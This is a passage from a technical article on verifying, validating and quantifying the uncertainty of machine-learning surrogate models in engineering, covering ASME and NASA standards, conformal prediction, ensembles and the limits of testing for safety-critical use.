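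### From simple tests to the real system

Jakeman and colleagues recommend describing four domains, each a set of conditions in which the model has to work. They illustrate the domains with the Greenland glacier model mentioned earlier.

| Domain | What the model predicts | What engineers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The whole ice sheet in simplified cases | Known solutions |
| Calibration | The surface speed of the Humboldt Glacier | Measured speeds |
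| Validation | How fast the line where the ice begins to float has moved in the last decade | Separate observations |
| Application | The change in the glacier's mass by 2100 | Nothing yet |

The physical processes usually become more complex from one row to the next, while the data become scarcer. Any of the last three domains may also extend beyond a learned model's training range. A network trained only on recent conditions may pass validation against data from the last decade and still be unreliable for predictions for 2100.

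For a complex machine, engineers often validate individual components first, then subsystems and finally the whole. Testing only the whole can hide errors that cancel. For example, the steady temperature rise of a car's brake disc is roughly

temperature rise = heat produced / (cooling coefficient × area).

If a model of a car's brake disc overestimates both the frictional heat and the cooling coefficient by 10%, it still predicts the right temperature. Separate tests of friction and cooling would reveal both errors, which may not cancel at another speed. But component tests can't replace a test of the whole car, because the wheel may block airflow that the disc receives in the laboratory.

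This approach is harder to apply to a single network that predicts the disc's temperature directly from the driving conditions. Such a network has no separate predictions of heat and cooling to test unless its developers include them as outputs.

### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

The difference between a prediction and a measurement is not exactly the model's error, because the measurement is uncertain too. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), now called VVUQ 20, takes this into account. If S is the simulated value and D is the measured value for the same conditions, the comparison error is

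E = S − D.

Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, breaks this difference down into four errors:

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D.

Here δ_model comes from the model's assumptions, δ_input from incorrect inputs such as the wind speed, δ_num from solving the equations numerically, and δ_D from the measurement. Engineers want to know δ_model. They don't know the other three errors, but they can estimate a standard uncertainty for each, which is like a standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

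u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

and the estimate of the model error is E ± u_val.

Suppose S = 105, D = 100, u_num = 1, u_input = 2 and u_D = 3. Then u_val = √14 ≈ 3.7, so the model error is 5 ± 3.7, or between 1.3 and 8.7. For normally distributed errors, this range corresponds to about 68% confidence. Multiplying the uncertainty by 1.96 gives the 95% range, which is 5 ± 7.3, or between −2.3 and 12.3. An engineer who needs the error to be below 10 can't yet be confident that it is, even though the observed difference is only 5.

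An uncertain input adds more uncertainty to a prediction when the output is more sensitive to that input. Drag is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so a 1% uncertainty in a wind tunnel's speed leads to about 2% uncertainty in the predicted drag. A surrogate makes this calculation easier when there are many inputs, because engineers can run it for thousands of plausible input combinations and see how much the output varies.

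If E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E. If E is smaller than u_val, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, but those may be large. If u_D were 20 in the example, the difference of 5 would be well within the uncertainty, yet the model could easily be wrong by 20. A model would therefore pass a test of agreement within the uncertainty more easily if the experiment were poor. Dowding, Eça and Roache (2020) stress that VVUQ 20 estimates the model error and is not a pass/fail test; whether the error is acceptable is a separate decision.

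Validation usually involves more than one measurement. ASME's supplement *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (VVUQ 20.1, 2024) combines several locations, times or quantities into one assessment and accounts for uncertainties they share. Suppose a model's prediction is 3 units above the reading at each of ten pressure sensors, and each sensor has an uncertainty of 3. If the sensors' errors are independent, the average difference has an uncertainty of only 3/√10 ≈ 0.9, so the model is almost certainly wrong. But if a technician calibrated all ten sensors against one inaccurate reference, the uncertainty of the average is still 3, and the reference alone could explain the difference.

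#### Adding the surrogate's error

VVUQ 20 has no separate term for the error of a surrogate. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, extend the formula to

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D² + u_surr²).

This is their extension and is not part of the standard. If the 105 in the example came from a surrogate with u_surr = 2, u_val would be √18 ≈ 4.2, and the estimated error in the simulator's physics would be 5 ± 4.2.

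An engineer who plans to use the surrogate may only want to know how wrong its predictions are, whatever the cause. In that case the surrogate's error and the numerical error belong to the quantity being estimated:

total error = E − δ_input + δ_D.

The uncertainty then comes only from the inputs and the measurement, which gives 5 ± √(2² + 3²), or 5 ± 3.6. The same calculation applies to a model trained directly on experiments, since no simulator is involved.

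### An early worked case

Kirsch and colleagues applied their extended formula to the NACA 0012, a symmetrical aerofoil that NASA uses as a standard test case for turbulence models. Their surrogate was a small neural network that predicts lift and drag coefficients from the angle of the aerofoil and the Reynolds number. They trained it on simulations at three Reynolds numbers (2, 6 and 8.95 million) and angles between −10 and 10 degrees. They then compared its predictions with wind-tunnel data that NASA published in 1988.

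In cross-validation against the simulator, the root-mean-square error was about 0.0006 for the lift coefficient and 0.0002 for the drag coefficient. The drag error is roughly 2% of this aerofoil's drag coefficient, which is around 0.01. Against the wind-tunnel data, the errors were much larger but stayed below 20% over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift errors near an angle of zero, where lift is almost zero and even a small error is large in relative terms.

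The surrogate's errors closely followed the simulator's, so most of them came from the simulator. More training data from the same simulator would have done little to reduce them. Most of the errors were also larger than the estimated uncertainty, so they were probably real model errors that engineers might be able to correct for.

The researchers also had measurements at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations. The surrogate was about as accurate there as at the other three Reynolds numbers. This suggests that it can interpolate between Reynolds numbers, but does not test it outside its training range.

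The uncertainty estimates were the weakest part of the study. Kirsch and colleagues did not quantify the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, and they had to infer the measurement uncertainty from a remark in the NASA report about repeat tests. To estimate u_surr, they ran the training and prediction process 100 times and took the difference between the largest and the average prediction at each angle. This captures the variation between networks but not errors they all share. Most of the wind-tunnel data fell outside the resulting intervals.

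The case also shows why experimental details matter. NASA's engineers glued grit to the aerofoil to make the flow turbulent. Kirsch, Fathi and Rider's (2024) slides on the study, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction*, quote the NASA report's finding that grit wrapped around the front edge lowered the maximum lift-to-drag ratio by 20–30% compared with grit placed slightly further back. An engineer who picked the wrong set of measurements could blame the model for a difference caused by the grit.

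### Correcting a surrogate with wind-tunnel data

Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) used measurements to correct a surrogate in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*. They trained a network on about 2,300 simulations of NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner shape. The network reproduced the simulator's lift, drag and pitching moment with an R² above 0.99. But at 85% of the speed of sound, its predicted pressures differed visibly from wind-tunnel measurements, especially around the shock wave on the wing.

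The measurements came from pressure-sensitive paint, which shows the pressure over most of the wing's surface. They covered nine angles at each of two speeds. Kulkarni and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained a small second network to predict the measured pressure from the first network's internal values. At the two angles left out of training, the average error was 2.3–2.7% of the range of measured pressures.

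A sensible test for any surrogate of this kind is whether it does better than simple interpolation between neighbouring measurements. The corrected surrogate did better in all four cases. At the higher speed and an angle of 3 degrees, its R² was 0.952, compared with 0.756 for interpolation.

Only two of the four test cases, those at 3 degrees, were fully held out, because the two at 1.5 degrees served as the tuning set. Both held-out cases had training measurements at angles on either side. The researchers did not test the correction at other speeds or on other wing shapes. They compared only pressures with wind-tunnel measurements, not the lift and drag that designers usually need. All the authors work for Luminary AI, and the training simulations came from Luminary's own software.

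### How fitting to measurements can hide an error

A correction fitted to measurements can combine the effects of several causes. The wing in the wind tunnel bent under load, while the simulations assumed a rigid wing. In published tests of the same wind-tunnel model, the wing tip moved about 25 millimetres and twisted about half a degree. Kulkarni and colleagues' correction learned the combined effect of this bending, errors in the turbulence model and anything else that differed. A full-size wing with a different stiffness would bend by a different amount, so the correction could make predictions for that wing worse.

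Calibration can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a hot plate in a room at 20 °C loses heat both to the air and by radiation. A model includes only the air:

heat loss per unit area = h × (plate temperature − room temperature).

Suppose the true value of h is 10 watts per square metre per degree and the plate radiates 90% as well as a perfect black surface. At 100 °C, the plate loses 800 watts per square metre to the air and about 612 by radiation. An engineer who calibrates the model to the total of 1,412 gets h = 17.6, and the model then matches the measurement exactly. At 400 °C, the true loss is about 13,900 watts per square metre, but the calibrated model predicts only 6,700.

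Independent data from the same conditions would not expose this mistake. A second laboratory testing an identical plate at 100 °C would confirm the prediction. A better check is to measure h separately, for example with a polished plate that radiates very little. The result would be about 10 instead of 17.6, showing that the calibrated value was compensating for something else. The mixing coefficient in the critical heat flux experiments raised the same concern, because researchers had chosen its recommended value to suit one formula.

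The weights of a neural network have no physical meaning, so engineers can't check them against separate measurements. They have to rely more on tests in conditions that differ from those in the training and calibration data.

### Blind prediction

In a blind prediction, the modellers commit to their predictions before they see the measurements. This is stronger evidence than matching known results, because modellers who know the answer can keep adjusting the mesh, the turbulence model or the choice of data until the results agree. Suppose each of ten reasonable versions of a model has an independent 20% chance of matching a measurement by luck. The chance that at least one of them matches is

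1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Even honest modellers can bias a validation, because people naturally look for mistakes when a result disagrees with the data and stop looking when it agrees. To prevent this, modellers should set the uncertainty of each prediction, the acceptable error and the list of test cases before comparing the predictions with the data.

*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) reports two such tests on models of microfluidic devices, which produce tiny droplets or particles in narrow channels. Zhang rebuilt a published model of droplet size and found that its average error was 5.3% on random splits of its own data but 11.0% on 64 measurements from other publications.

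For the blind tests, Zhang set aside all the results for one surfactant (a soap-like additive) in one dataset, and all the results from a second laboratory in another. Zhang did this before any analysis and revealed the withheld results only once. Both validations were negative. Accuracy on random splits also did not predict which types of model would do best on the withheld data.

Once the results are known, they can no longer provide a blind test. Zhang therefore uses any model chosen afterwards only to diagnose what went wrong, and requires a new, uninspected dataset before making another claim. Both datasets were already public, so the tests were blind only if Zhang followed the procedure. Predictions made before anyone runs the experiment do not have this weakness.

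Measurements from a failed validation can still be used to improve the model. In later tests on data that were no longer sealed, Zhang updated models with up to 20 measurements from the new setting, aiming to bring the error within 1.25 times what developers would have reported from their original data. This worked in 90% of cases with a new laboratory but only 40% with a new device. For new chemicals, it worked in 94% of cases, or 27% under a stricter reading of the rules.

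Blind tests are most informative in conditions where a wrong model would probably fail. Making an easy test blind does not make it harder, so the calibrated hot-plate model would pass a test at 100 °C either way.

### Beyond the validation domain

Engineers using ASME's VVUQ 20 standard can estimate a model's error only at the points where they have measurements. Interpolation and extrapolation are outside the standard's scope and are left to engineering judgment. Yet engineers often build a model because they cannot test the conditions that interest them.

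Engineers can estimate a model's error between validation points by fitting a curve to the errors observed at those points. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi tried this in *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, a follow-up to their aerofoil study, and checked the estimates at held-out points. The method depends on the error changing smoothly. It could fail if the flow separates from the wing between two validation points, because the lift then changes abruptly.

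A trend in the errors can also be a sign that a model will be less accurate outside the tested range. Engineers who tested the hot-plate model would find that it overestimates the heat loss by 4% at 80 °C and underestimates it by 4% at 120 °C. The average of these errors is zero, but the trend suggests that the model will underestimate the heat loss by more as the plate gets hotter, and at 400 °C its estimate is 52% too low.

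To put a firm limit on the error outside the validation domain, engineers need to know how fast it can grow. If the error changes by at most K per unit of distance from a validation point x₀, then

|error at x| ≤ |error at x₀| + K × |x − x₀|.

K is hard to find because measurements inside the domain show how fast the error changes there, but not beyond it. Knowledge of the physics can sometimes make up for the missing measurements. An engineer who knows that radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature can calculate how much heat the model will miss at 400 °C.

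Engineers also have to decide which uncertainties still apply in the new conditions. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories call uncertainties "traveling" if they belong to the model, not just to the validation test. A faulty wind-tunnel sensor has no effect on a car on the road, but an error in the turbulence model carries over to predictions about that car. The sensor still matters indirectly, because it limits how accurately engineers can estimate the turbulence model's error.

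Engineers can sometimes test a smaller or simpler version of the real system. The nuclear industry uses scaled-down facilities because it cannot test a full reactor in an accident. According to ASME, a separate standard, VVUQ 30.1, covers how to analyse the effects of the differences between such a facility and the real plant.

Jakeman and colleagues report some progress in estimating extrapolation errors for hybrid models, which combine reliable physical equations with a less reliable part. Because the reliable equations still hold in the new conditions, engineers can concentrate on the possible error in the other part. For purely learned models, they conclude that reliable methods for estimating these errors still require significant research. Until such methods exist, engineers who want to use such a model beyond its validation domain have to take measurements closer to the intended conditions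 or limit what they use the model for.

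## Can a model's own uncertainty estimate warn of its failures?

A model's uncertainty estimate can warn of some failures but not all. Many learned models give an interval with each prediction, such as a drag of 100 ± 4 newtons. These intervals are usually reliable for cases that resemble the training data, but they are often far too narrow in unfamiliar conditions. Checking the inputs alone also cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs.

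### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy. For example, two samples of the same concrete mix do not break at exactly the same load. It can also be uncertain because the model has too little data to determine the answer. Researchers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the model's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, add the two as variances:

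σ²_prediction = σ²_data + σ²_model.

If the noise in a strength test has a standard deviation of 3 MPa and the model's uncertainty from limited test data contributes 4 MPa, the combined standard deviation is 5 MPa. More tests can reduce the 4 MPa, but the total will never fall below 3 MPa.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources of uncertainty in a learned model: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable type of model and the randomness of training. These sources overlap, so developers can usually estimate only their combined effect.

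Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. It also has to be narrow enough to be useful, because an interval from zero to infinity would cover every drag measurement.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is

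ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. Developers choose a kernel, fit its constants to the data, and calculate the distribution of the output at a new input. Suppose the output has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s before any measurements. After one exact measurement y₁, the result at distance d is

prediction = ρy₁, standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²).

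The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction. If s is 10 and ℓ is 1, the interval is ±2.0 at a distance of 0.1 from the data and ±19.6 at a distance of 3, so it widens with distance, as it should. But the width at a distance of 3 depends on the kernel, because there are no data nearby to set it. If ℓ were 5, the interval there would be only ±10.8.

### Ensembles of networks

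Developers can also train several networks on the same data with different random seeds. The average of their predictions serves as the ensemble's prediction, and their spread indicates its ignorance. In a deep ensemble, each network predicts the noise variance too, and

total variance = average noise variance + variance of the predictions.

Suppose five networks predict 98, 98, 100, 101 and 103, and each gives a noise variance of 4. The variance of the predictions is 3.6, so the total variance is 7.6 and the 95% interval is 100 ± 5.4.

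Using an ensemble's spread to estimate uncertainty assumes that its networks disagree where they are wrong. Training makes them agree near the training data but not elsewhere, so their spread often grows in unfamiliar conditions. However, the networks may also share a bias, as *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022) warns, and their spread would not show it.

In four case studies of neural network interatomic potentials, Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, found that ensembles often underestimated their errors on unfamiliar configurations. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) describes 30 networks trained on liquid silicon. The spread of their predictions was a reasonable guide to their error for the liquid, but for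 three crystal structures the spread varied widely with the crystal's volume while the error stayed large and almost constant.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's errors on cases that its developers did not use for training. It works with any model. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n calibration cases.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one.
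3. For a coverage of 1 − α, calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the kth smallest error.
4. Report each new prediction as f(x) ± q.

Suppose the errors on nine calibration cases are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.8 newtons. For 90% coverage, k is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the largest error, and a prediction of 100 newtons becomes 100 ± 3.8. The method guarantees that

probability that f(x) − q ≤ y ≤ f(x) + q is at least 1 − α,

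provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and it falls outside the interval only if it is the largest. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so a poor model simply gets a wide interval. With fewer than nine calibration cases, no finite interval from this method can guarantee 90%.

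The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A set of nine independent calibration cases has a 13% chance of giving an interval whose true coverage is below 80%.

The coverage of a model's uncertainty intervals is an average over all new cases, so it can hide poor coverage of the most important ones. Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested a surrogate that predicts how fast instabilities grow at the edge of a fusion plasma. Its 90% intervals covered 89.9% of familiar cases overall, but only 78.4% of the most unstable ones. Calibrating separately for different ranges of predicted growth rate raised this to 88.4%.

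Another remedy is to divide each calibration error by an estimate σ(x) of its typical size and report f(x) ± qσ(x). Cazzola and colleagues compared these adaptive intervals with constant-width ones for critical heat flux, using 300 calibration cases and a coverage target of 95%. The constant-width intervals covered 93.1% of test cases, a shortfall that chance could explain. The adaptive intervals covered 96.9% and were narrower on average. The test cases came from the same series of experiments as the training data, so these results are evidence only about familiar conditions.

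Exchangeability can fail even when conditions do not change. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines from repeated sensor readings. Their 95% split conformal intervals covered 96% of cases from new engines when they calibrated on engines absent from training. Coverage fell to 90% when they drew the calibration readings at random, so that the same engines also appeared in training. As in the bearing experiments, the errors on familiar engines were too small to represent those on new ones.

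### How the intervals perform under shift

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, under a mild and a severe shift from the training data. In the mild shift, the new cases come disproportionately from one end of a range that the training data still cover. The severe shift requires extrapolation in five datasets, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from younger samples. In the other two, the new cases come from a new type of engine fault or from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

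The table shows average coverage for five of the methods, each with a 95% target. The last column gives the average interval width under severe shift as a share of the output's full range.

| Method | Familiar cases | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
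| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, finite intervals only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

Extrapolation reduced coverage the most. Across the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval, coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two.

One of the extrapolation tasks was to predict the heating needs of buildings with a glazing ratio of 40%, after training on ratios up to 25%. The true average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two methods based on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned for 25% glazing, because a tree's output stays constant beyond its training range. Conformal calibration added a margin based on the trees' small errors on buildings within that range, so the two methods' intervals contained the true value for only 2% to 4% of the new cases.

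Gaussian processes did better on average, but their intervals were often too wide to be useful. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one kernel's intervals covered every case but were twice as wide as the output's full range. When the researchers chose the kernel that did best in familiar conditions, coverage fell to 80%. On the building data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. The researchers could not tell from data in familiar conditions which kernel would suit new ones.

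The deep ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across datasets. The intervals were still too narrow, but an engineer could use their widths to decide which predictions to check first.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If there are too few of these, it returns an infinite interval, which gives no usable answer. This happened for 85% of cases under severe shift. An infinite interval is the right result when the calibration data contain nothing comparable, but the engineer still needs a prediction from another source. The finite intervals were not always reliable either. On the concrete data, only 3% of cases received one, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

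Zhang found a similar loss of coverage for the microfluidic droplet model whose error doubled on data from other publications. The model's nominal 90% intervals covered 91% of cases on random splits but only 55% of the 64 outside measurements. In a later analysis, Zhang calibrated the intervals on device geometries absent from training. This raised coverage on the outside measurements from 52% to 85% but increased their average width from 34 to 90 micrometres.

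### A link that disappeared

A single undertrained network can make an ensemble's spread seem a better guide to error than it is. In an early version of the fusion study, Vakhshouri reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between spread and error, but one network had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. Once all the networks were trained, the correlation on familiar cases was about zero.

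A single bad network can make an ensemble's spread correlate with its error. Suppose four of five networks are correct and the fifth is off by e. The average is then off by e/5 and the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.4|e|, so both grow with |e|. With every network trained, the errors on familiar cases were nearly uniform, so there was little variation for the spread to predict. Vakhshouri therefore kept the spread only to flag unfamiliar inputs.

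### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest check is whether each input falls within its training range. This misses unfamiliar combinations of inputs that are individually within range, which a convex hull around the training data can detect. With 20 inputs, however, almost every new case may lie outside the hull of a few thousand training cases, so the hull no longer separates ordinary cases from unusual ones.

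A distance gives a graded answer. The Mahalanobis distance allows for correlations between the inputs:

D(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)],

where m is the mean of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix. Suppose two inputs have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1.5, 1.5) is at a distance of 1.5, but (1.5, −1.5) is at 6.7, even though a range check would treat them alike. If engineers set the threshold at the 99th percentile for familiar cases, about 1% of such cases will cause false alarms.

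Vakhshouri tested two alarms on a surrogate trained on plasmas with less triangular cross-sections and used on more triangular ones. The surrogate's 90% intervals covered only 85.3% of the new cases. The alarm based on distance flagged 22% of these cases. The alarm based on the ensemble's spread flagged only 2%, but 92% of those fell outside their intervals. If engineers sent every flagged case to the simulator, the intervals would cover 92.5% of the rest. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it needs confirmation on new data.

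The two kinds of alarm can complement each other. For a plasma from the DIII-D tokamak, a fusion device in California, overall quantities such as size and magnetic field were within the training range, but the pressure profile was more sharply peaked than the training profiles. The networks' predictions differed enough to trigger the ensemble alarm. In a test of another surrogate, the ensemble alarm flagged all three tokamaks missing from the training data and none of three plasmas included in it. For JET, one of the missing tokamaks, the surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while the simulator gave 1.81. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the alarm works, and Vakhshouri's company developed this surrogate.

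A warning measure can also appear to identify bad predictions when it only separates the data by source. Zhang screened the 64 outside measurements by their distance to the nearest training cases. Of the 26 cases kept, 24 had errors below 10 micrometres, compared with 38 of the full 64. But the screen kept or rejected all the measurements from each source together, and it rejected the other 14 accurate predictions. Ranking cases by channel size separated small errors from large ones better than distance did.

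### Why inputs are not enough

Two cases can have the same recorded inputs but different outputs, as with the fly ash from another power station. If one surfactant produces droplets of 100 micrometres and another with identical recorded properties produces droplets of 120, a prediction of 100 ± 5 is right for the first and wrong for the second, and no check on the recorded inputs can distinguish the two.

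A trained model also calculates its uncertainty estimate from the inputs, so the same argument applies to that estimate. Without new measurements, the only protection is an interval wide enough to include both outcomes, or additional inputs that distinguish them.

Zhang's sealed test of an unseen surfactant came close to this situation. All 87 cases passed the range check, but the average error was 19.8% and the 90% intervals covered only 45% of cases. In the test on data from a second laboratory, the range check flagged 39 of 57 cases as outside the training ranges, but the 18 cases within them still had a median error of 88%.

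In the air-quality data, the same problem developed over time. Lawal and colleagues trained models on readings taken before December 2004 and used them through the following winter. For every input, at most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the training range, but cold weather and ageing had changed the sensor's response. In each month from December to March, a Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered only 69% to 74% of cases.

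### Recalibrating with new measurements

A few outputs from the new conditions can provide information about a model's errors that the inputs do not. When Vakhshouri recalibrated the fusion surrogate on 30 simulations of the new plasma shape, average coverage returned to 90.3%, with intervals of ±0.026 compared with ±0.016 in familiar conditions. Ten simulations also restored average coverage but gave intervals of ±0.055. Using 100 instead of 30 narrowed the intervals only to ±0.024.

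The result depends on which 30 cases engineers draw. In the worst 5% of draws, coverage was 82% or less, close to what the theory predicts for a calibration set of that size. Engineers should choose the cases at random. If they pick the ones where the networks disagree most, the calibration errors no longer represent the errors on ordinary new cases, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Recalibration corrects the interval but not the prediction, so developers have to update the model to improve the prediction. After the blind surfactant test, Zhang added small decision trees to the original model and fitted them to measurements of the new surfactant. Two measurements reduced the median error from 19.9% to 8.9%, and 20 reduced it to 4.2%. For the second laboratory, none of the methods tested reliably improved on the original model.

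Two measurements can indicate whether updating a model is worthwhile. Zhang simulated deciding whether to update for 106 groups of existing data, each representing a new device, material or source. Updating usually helped more when the model's errors on the two measurements were similar in size and direction. The improvement had a correlation of 0.80 with this consistency, but only −0.07 with the overlap between the new and old inputs.

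Uncertainty intervals can greatly reduce the amount of simulation needed when new cases are similar to the training data. Vakhshouri screened 42 operating conditions against a limit on the growth rate. The procedure accepted a condition if its whole interval was below the limit, rejected it if the whole interval was above, and left the rest for the simulator. Across a range of limits, all 289 decisions made without the simulator were correct. The surrogate screened the 42 conditions in about two seconds, whereas simulating them all would take roughly 12 hours. These conditions lay between those in the training data, so the result does not extend to a new device.

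### What practitioners still lack

Nuclear engineers often use surrogates to calculate how uncertain inputs affect a simulator's output. Wu and colleagues found that most such studies left out the surrogate's own uncertainty, especially when the surrogate was a neural network. Leaving it out makes the final uncertainty estimate too small, just as ignoring experimental uncertainty would.

Engineers who include an uncertainty estimate have to choose among methods that can disagree. Wu and colleagues compared three on measurements of neutron levels in SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. All three predicted the measurements well, but their uncertainty intervals differed. A deep ensemble gave the narrowest, and dropout, which repeats a prediction with different parts of the network switched off at random, gave the widest. According to the review, the ensemble may underestimate uncertainty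 where the data vary most, while dropout may overestimate it in stable regions.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues knew of no application of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. Cazzola and colleagues published one the following year, so the choice of methods is growing, but there are few agreed ways to judge them. The review found very few quantitative measures for verifying and validating learned models, and it described its framework as tentative. In particular, engineers still need a way to measure whether a model applies to new conditions.

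## What evidence is needed before a learned model is used in safety-critical design?

The evidence needed depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. For the most serious uses, engineers cannot run enough tests to demonstrate a very low failure rate, so they also add safety margins and independent checks, and limit the conditions in which they rely on the model.

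### Reliance and harm

ASME's VVUQ 40 standard covers medical devices, but its main rule could apply to any model. The more a decision relies on the model, and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision, the more evidence the model needs.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak stress in a metal bracket. A designer could use it to pick ten promising shapes out of a thousand, then simulate them and physically test the best one. A wrong prediction would mostly waste time, because the simulator or the test should expose a weak bracket before anyone depends on it. The surrogate might also reject a good shape, but that would reduce the bracket's performance, not its safety. A low held-out error and an audit of the designs the search selects may be enough evidence for this use.

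The manufacturer could instead use the same surrogate, with the same held-out error, to replace the strength test that certifies the bracket. Nothing later in the process would then catch an underestimated stress, so this use needs measurements from real brackets, evidence that new brackets fall within the tested range, and a margin for the remaining error.

Some uses fall in between. ASME's technical report VVUQ 40.1 applies the standard to a model of the tibial tray, the metal plate that surgeons fix to the top of the shinbone in a knee replacement. The model identifies the worst-case size, which the manufacturer still physically tests for fatigue. If the model identifies the wrong size, the weakest tray goes untested.

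NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) puts possible harm and the model's influence on the decision in a grid. Engineers rate the harm from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic, such as a death or the total loss of a vehicle). They rate the model's influence from 1 to 5, according to what other information supports the decision.

| Influence of the model | I | II | III | IV | V |
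|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: the model is the only information | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| 4: mostly the model, with some support from similar systems or another model | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3: the model and other evidence carry similar weight | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2: mostly other evidence | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
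| 1: almost entirely observations of the real system | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

A "Full" rating marks a model as a clear candidate for meeting all 43 of the standard's requirements. "Discretion" means that project managers and NASA's technical authority decide together, and "Optional" means there is no pressing need. If the possible harm is catastrophic, a project can avoid a "Full" rating only by reducing the model's influence to level 2 or below, which requires test data from the real system.

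NASA also grades validation evidence by level. Level 2 requires the model's key outputs to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires all outputs to agree with the real system over its full operating range. A test on held-out simulations involves no physical system, so by itself it probably could not take a surrogate past level 1.

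Barna Szabó, whose company sells engineering simulation software, objects that such grades measure process instead of accuracy. An engineer who must report a spacecraft's safety margins to within 3% needs an estimate of the error in those margins, and a validation grade of 3 out of 4 does not provide one. He is right about the grades, but the handbook accompanying the standard (NASA, 2026) also expects engineers to report the uncertainty of their results and any acceptance criteria the model failed to meet. These reports are useful only if the project has set numerical limits in advance.

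### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation regulators generally expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−λt). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

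t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

Under the rule of three for continuous operation, showing that a failure rate is no higher than one in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a rational observer should believe after t hours without a failure. If the observer starts out considering every failure rate equally likely, the probability that the system survives another s hours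 is

∫ t exp(−λt) exp(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s),

where the integral runs over all positive values of λ. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000 hours but only a 1% chance of surviving another million. An observer with good prior reasons to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons and not from the test.

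For a model used in design, the number of designs matters more than the number of hours. To show that a surrogate dangerously underestimates stress in fewer than one design in a million, engineers would need about three million independent comparisons without a failure. If each comparison took as much computing as the car airflow simulations described earlier (about 20,000 core-hours), the total would be 60 billion core-hours, and the comparisons would still only check the surrogate against its simulator.

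A distribution shift can also invalidate the result, and the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the model.

### What engineers use instead

#### Margins and independent checks

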